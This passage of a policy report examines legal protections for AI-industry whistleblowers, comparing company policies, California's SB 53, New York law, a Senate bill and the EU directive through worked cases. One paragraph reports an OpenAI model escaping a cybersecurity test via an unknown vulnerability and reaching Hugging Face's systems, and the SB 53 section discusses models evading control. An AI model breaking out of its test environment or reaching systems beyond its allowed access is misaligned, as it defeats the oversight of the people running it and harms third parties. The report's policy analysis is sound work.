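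The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that only Palmen and the benefits division's management team had seen the memo that year. Government auditors received it in March 2020 but decided it was outside the scope of their report, according to an investigation by the accounting firm PwC. Parliament got it in October 2020, after a member asked for it. The junior minister responsible called it a very apt analysis in her letter to the Tweede Kamer. The government also conceded to the Tweede Kamer that acting on the memo could have spared the 300 parents a great deal of suffering. Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of compensating parents.

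Palmen was reporting unlawful conduct to people who had asked for her opinion, so a ban on retaliation would have done little for the parents. Nobody had to answer the memo or show it to anyone else. A rule requiring managers to answer legal warnings in writing and send a copy to the auditors might have helped more.

### What companies promise their staff

If her manager does nothing, the tester can try the company's internal channel. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its policy on such reports. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies, so the tester would have had to find a rule the company was breaking. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), also invites reports of anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers or society. The company promises not to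 tolerate retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. Staff can report anonymously, and OpenAI acknowledges their right to go to government agencies.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for such policies, found the new version much better than the old one. AIWI welcomed OpenAI's promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But the policy has no appeal procedure. It also does not make clear whether workers could enforce its promises in court, or how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers, who would defend OpenAI if the tester sued.

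AIWI's *AI Companies* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and counts only OpenAI's whistleblowing policy as fully public. Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). None of the six companies publishes figures on what happens to reports or to the people who make them.

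Limited evidence suggests that staff do not trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former workers at leading AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one worker expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using theirs. A former employee said that managers were automatically told when someone attended training on how to report. But AIWI gives no percentages, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a campaign group. AIWI is running a larger survey, developed with Coventry University, which does not seem to have produced results yet.

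Reporting internally can also leave a worker with less legal protection. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects workers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A worker who follows company policy and tells her employer first may therefore lose her job before that protection begins. In research cited by AIWI, more than nine in ten workers who brought retaliation cases against companies under federal law had reported internally. This doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier, because most people report internally first. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received SEC rewards had done this, according to the agency's 2021 report.

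### Dangerous but legal

Reporting to a regulator might protect the tester better, but in most of the United States the law protects her only if she reports something illegal. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that California's general whistleblower law covers private employees who report violations of a law or regulation. Testing a powerful model in a poorly secured environment doesn't obviously break any law. Federal law has no general whistleblower protection for private-sector workers, only separate rules for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

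Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test through an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned a government body beforehand. An employee who reported the accident afterwards would probably have had more protection, because she could more easily have argued that someone had broken the law once the model had entered another company's computers.

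The same gap affects people who work for deployers. When SB 947 applies in California, the parcel company's manager will be reporting a breach of the law when she says that she approves two hundred dismissals a week without opening the files. In a state with no rule on automated dismissals, she would only be complaining about a bad practice. A new duty of human oversight therefore also helps protect workers who report that an employer is ignoring it.

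The argument for protecting only reports of illegality is that employers and courts can look up what the law forbids, whereas engineers disagree about which AI systems are dangerous. An employer might have to keep someone who treats every product launch as a catastrophe. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that US government employees have long had protection when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and that courts have managed to apply this test. New York uses a similar test for private employees. California's SB 53 protects some warnings of catastrophic risk, which matters because about two-thirds of the top 50 AI companies are based there, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

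In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, which they can do anonymously through her office's website (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). James can already enforce laws on data security, fraud and hacking. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report safety incidents quickly. In November she announced a new AI enforcement unit (James, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, 2026).

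The tester's warning would be most useful to James if it contradicted the company's published account of its safety measures. Otherwise, James might have no law to enforce. An anonymous form also does little to hide who sent a warning when only four people have seen a test result.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

A worker who has given up on managers and regulators may resign and speak publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, so outsiders were slow to learn of it.

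Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. He put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth, according to case studies by AIWI. A forum post that AIWI cites estimated that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. After journalists reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. The company changed its position because of bad publicity, since the law gave Kokotajlo little help.

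On 4 June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning anyone except the companies that might be failing to act.

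The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support open discussion of them. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that workers should first use the anonymous route, once an adequate one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But they did not explain who would decide whether a process had failed, and a worker and her employer would often disagree about that.

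In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report securities violations to it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before they raised concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to stop such reports. Five senators demanded information from its chief executive, Sam Altman. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action, but OpenAI published its first reporting policy that October.

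Other companies keep former staff quiet in different ways. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, wrote a book criticizing the company. Its parent, Meta, used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book. Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, so the public may never hear the evidence.

Talking to a journalist anonymously avoids some of these problems. AIWI found 16 cases in which AI insiders did so between March 2025 and February 2026. One concerned OpenAI's efforts to trace leaks. Its security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that could search staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to information that appeared in the news.

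### Proving why someone lost her job

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica for verified adults, and had raised concerns about child safety. TechSpot (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

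Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The timing is suspicious, but an employee who raises a concern can also commit misconduct, and a company must be able to act on that misconduct. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the matter, such as the colleague's complaint and the managers' messages about it. The driver has the same problem when he tries to find out why the parcel company fired him.

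Beiermeister might struggle to win a retaliation case even if she could prove that OpenAI fired her for objecting. California law makes retaliation easier to prove, because once a worker shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this helps only if the report qualifies for protection. Erotica for adults is generally legal, so she would probably need to show that she reasonably believed the product would break a law, perhaps one that protects children.

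Whistleblowers who win legal cases may still not recover their careers. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. AIWI reports that he won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed in April 2026. An engineer who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year could reasonably conclude that the law does not make speaking up worth the risk.

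### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could use a leaked training method, and the company could not make it secret again. Security is a stronger reason, because if the tester published the exact weakness in the enclosure, someone could exploit it before the company fixed it. She could also be wrong, since another team may have already added a safeguard against the alarming result she saw. A false alarm in the press could damage the company and frighten the public needlessly.

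Companies also worry that outside reporting channels will weaken their internal ones. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises employers, warns that the large rewards the US Justice Department offers to whistleblowers may make it harder to persuade staff to report problems internally. This is a fair concern, since a manager can often fix a fault before a government department can open a case. But it assumes that the manager will act, and Palmen's manager did not.

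These arguments justify limits on what workers may publish. They are much weaker as reasons to keep information from a regulator, which can protect trade secrets and check whether an alarm is mistaken before anyone else hears of it. They do not justify OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements, which stopped people from saying they thought the company was careless. A confidentiality clause could have protected the company's secrets without doing that.

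## Laws and bills that protect AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53 specifically protects AI whistleblowers, and S. 1792, a bill in the US Senate, would protect them nationally. New York and the EU mostly rely on general whistleblower laws that also apply to AI companies. A tester who thinks a model could break out of its test environment would have quite different rights under each of these.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, general law | US Senate, S. 1792 (not passed) | EU, 2019 directive |
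|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of the largest model developers who work on certain safety risks | Current and former employees and individual contractors of nearly any private employer | The same groups, at almost any employer | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff |
| What they may report | Danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to such a danger | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
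| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Usually a supervisor first, then a public body | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | The employer or an authority, and in some cases the public |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to think the information is true |
| Remedy | Damages, court orders, legal fees | The job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | The job back, double back pay, other damages | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
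| Can a contract remove the right? | It cannot ban reports, but the law does not mention arbitration | No express rule | No, and it cannot require arbitration first | No, and it cannot require arbitration first |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, though others have probably passed the threshold since.

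The law protects a warning about danger only if it comes from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model and harm from the theft of its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The tester probably qualifies. An engineer who guards the company's network might too, because the incidents include theft, but LawAI thinks a court could limit the term to the safety team or even to part of it. Employees have to decide whether to speak up without knowing how a court would read the term.

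The danger must also be large. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A cyberattack directed by a criminal does not count, however large, unless the model also evades control. Hundreds of deaths also do not count if they happen in separate incidents. The tester may know that the model can evade control but be unable to tell whether it would then kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

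Employees outside the covered group can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports a breach of the law, including a breach of the new duties in SB 53. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A salesperson who learns that such a company skipped a test promised in its framework could therefore tell the attorney general. This protection may matter more than the rule on catastrophes, because checking whether a company ran a promised test is much easier than predicting how many people a model will harm.

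These larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Under such a rule, Palmen's memo on the Dutch childcare benefits would have reached people above the managers who ignored it.

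Anyone who reports in good faith may use SB 53's reporting channel, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. LawAI points out that a company could identify and punish someone who was sincere but lacked good evidence. SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify that person.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to stop while the case continues. The order stays in force during an appeal. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is $1 million.

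Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also calls the definition of a covered employee narrow, and complains that the law has no limitation period or proper set of remedies. The complaint about remedies seems overstated, since SB 53 provides for court orders and legal fees and leaves existing remedies in place. The complaint about eligibility is fair, because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate their models or attack them to find weaknesses, and SB 53 does not cover those contractors.

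From 1 January 2027 California's attorney general must report each year, in anonymised form, on the warnings received from covered employees.

### New York's older and broader law

New York protects whistleblowers through its ordinary labour law, which does not require the reported danger to be catastrophic. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* bars employers from punishing a worker for reporting something she reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects a worker who refuses to take part in such activity.

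A worker who wants to go to a public body must normally try to tell a supervisor first and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knows about the problem and will not act. If she misjudges whether an exception applies, she loses her protection. If she sues and the court finds that her claim had no basis, it can also order her to pay the employer's legal fees.

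New York's RAISE Act adds no protection from retaliation. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has safety and reporting duties much like SB 53's, but no whistleblower section. An earlier version had one that covered employees, contractors and corporate officers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes its removal to the amendments the governor signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) dates it to an earlier round.

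Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said his office thought existing labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. He is largely right about what workers may report, and the Act will add new breaches that they can report. But New York does not require an anonymous internal channel for reports.

### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would apply to almost any employer, including one that only uses AI. Under the bill, an "AI violation" could be a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill separately covers security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

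The bill's wording on danger is slightly narrower than it looks, because it concerns the employer's response. If the tester called a regulator within hours of finding the weakness, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. The bill also wouldn't protect the kind of public criticism that OpenAI's exit agreements banned.

A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit. But the complaint would follow the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which normally sets a 90-day deadline for filing, so a worker who relied on the six years could lose her claim.

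A whistleblower who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. An engineer on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay, while one who found a similar job within a week would receive almost none. It is unclear whether lost company shares would count as pay.

No contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration first. Congress is much better placed than the states to impose such a rule, because federal law favours arbitration agreements and overrides most state attempts to restrict them.

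S. 1792 does not seem to have passed either chamber. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them when it was introduced.

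It is uncertain whether the amendment survived. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section on these protections in its titles on procurement and research, but they could be elsewhere in the bill.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, House members from opposing parties, released a broader draft on 4 June, the Great American AI Act. It has its own whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues still consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

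The draft could also weaken Californians' existing protection. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The general whistleblower laws of California and New York would probably survive, since they apply to every industry. SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to AI developers, so a company could argue that the federal law overrides them. It could argue the same about the transparency duties, whose breach its staff can now report.

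### The European route

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, public health and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act, starting on 2 August 2026. A breach can include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule.

The directive also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 has no such rule, because both partners in a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area.

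The directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker may also go straight to an authority. She may go public if an authority has not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If the employer punishes her after she does any of this, it must prove it had a different, justified reason. The directive's deadlines help determine when other processes have failed, a question that *A Right to Warn* left open.

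The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and the office can send them questions and updates through the tool. For the tool's first eight months, Article 87 did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, and the directive protected them only if the conduct also broke rules in a field it already covered.

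The EU Whistleblower Directive still gives AI whistleblowers less protection than it appears to. A company that ignores the AI Act's postponed duties on high-risk systems is not yet breaching the Act. The directive also works through national laws, which differ on compensation. In March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered five member states to pay penalties for adopting these laws late.

### An engineer reports a weakened test

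Suppose an AI company runs a test that no law requires, to see whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model does alarmingly well. Managers remove the hardest questions, and the model passes. An engineer reports this to the government.

To be protected in California, she would have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The weakened test is poor evidence of such a danger because it shows only that nobody knows whether the model is safe. The original result would be much stronger evidence.

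She would be better protected if the company published the passing result without mentioning the change. SB 53 forbids misleading statements, and she could then reasonably believe that the company had made one. That belief would protect her even if a court later disagreed. She might therefore be safer waiting until the company has released the model, although a warning is most useful before then.

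In New York she could report the danger without estimating whether it threatened more than 50 people, and she would have the same protection as an individual contractor. She could probably skip telling her managers first, because they weakened the test.

S. 1792 would fit the case of an engineer who reports managers for making a test easier after a bad result, because that conduct looks very much like a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. The Great American AI Act might make the conduct illegal, because it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Until one of these bills passes, such an engineer has little protection in most states.

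In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Rewriting a test so that a model passes would at least defeat the purpose of that duty, so the EU Whistleblower Directive would probably protect an engineer who reported it. An engineer in California could send the same information to the EU's AI Office, but European law would probably not stop her American employer from firing her.

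### A nurse reports a faulty triage tool

Suppose a nurse notices that her hospital's triage software keeps ranking patients with serious infections as low risk. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and then she tells a regulator.

SB 53's protection for warnings about danger does not help her, because the hospital does not train frontier models and the software harms patients one at a time. An older California law is more useful because it forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality or safety of care, and she does not have to show that anyone broke the law.

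New York's general whistleblower law protects a nurse who reports AI software if she reasonably believes that it poses a substantial and specific danger to public health. A separate New York rule for health care employers also covers a significant threat to a particular patient, but only if the employer has violated a law or regulation. The nurse may therefore be unprotected if the software endangers a single patient with a rare condition and no law or regulation forbids its use.

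S. 1792 would cover her because it applies to employers that use AI. The hospital might try to rely on the bill's exclusion for common commercial products with embedded AI, but the bill's examples are word processors and map navigation, and triage software is not much like either.

In the EU, a whistleblower can already rely on the Whistleblower Directive to report emergency triage software that breaks the rules on medical devices, which count as product safety law. The AI Act will add further grounds for protection in December 2027, when its duties for emergency triage systems begin. The whistleblower would normally report to a national authority, since the AI Office mainly supervises general-purpose models.

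Laws that cover only developers don't protect people like the nurse, who see what a system does to patients. SB 947 protects some workers at deployers by banning retaliation against those who report violations of the bill's rules on firing.

### Rewards, contractors and a secure channel

Congress could authorize payments to AI whistleblowers like those the SEC makes to people who report securities fraud. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A large reward could support a whistleblower whose career is over, while a court order to rehire her may not.

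But a share of today's AI penalties would be small. The maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53 is $1 million, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than the $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. The engineer with the weakened test would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. Employers also worry that rewards would weaken their internal reporting channels. Rewards seem better suited to exposing clear breaches, such as a false safety statement, than to encouraging early warnings.

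The case for covering contractors is stronger, since they do some of the safety testing. Companies can object that they must be free to change suppliers, and that a contractor whose work has ended may claim retaliation. Courts already face the same problem when employees lose their jobs in layoffs, and New York's law covers contractors despite it.

Outside testing firms are harder to protect. New York's law does not help a firm that a developer drops after a bad report, because the firm is itself an employer. S. 1792 may not help either, because it protects individuals from whoever pays them. The EU directive also protects companies that a whistleblower owns or works for, so a developer that cancelled the contract in retaliation might have to compensate the firm.

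A secure government channel would help both employees and contractors. California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but LawAI notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for the officials who receive them. Opponents can argue that a government database of unfixed weaknesses in powerful models would attract hackers and foreign spies. Officials should therefore ask for only a short summary at first and collect the technical details in person. The risk doesn't justify having no channel, since a worker without one may go to a journalist.

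Finding qualified staff to run the reporting channel may be harder than making it secure. LawAI says that California's attorney general needs specialised expertise to evaluate these reports and has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. An engineer who reports a weakened test will have risked her job for nothing if the official who reads her report cannot tell a weakened test from an improved one.
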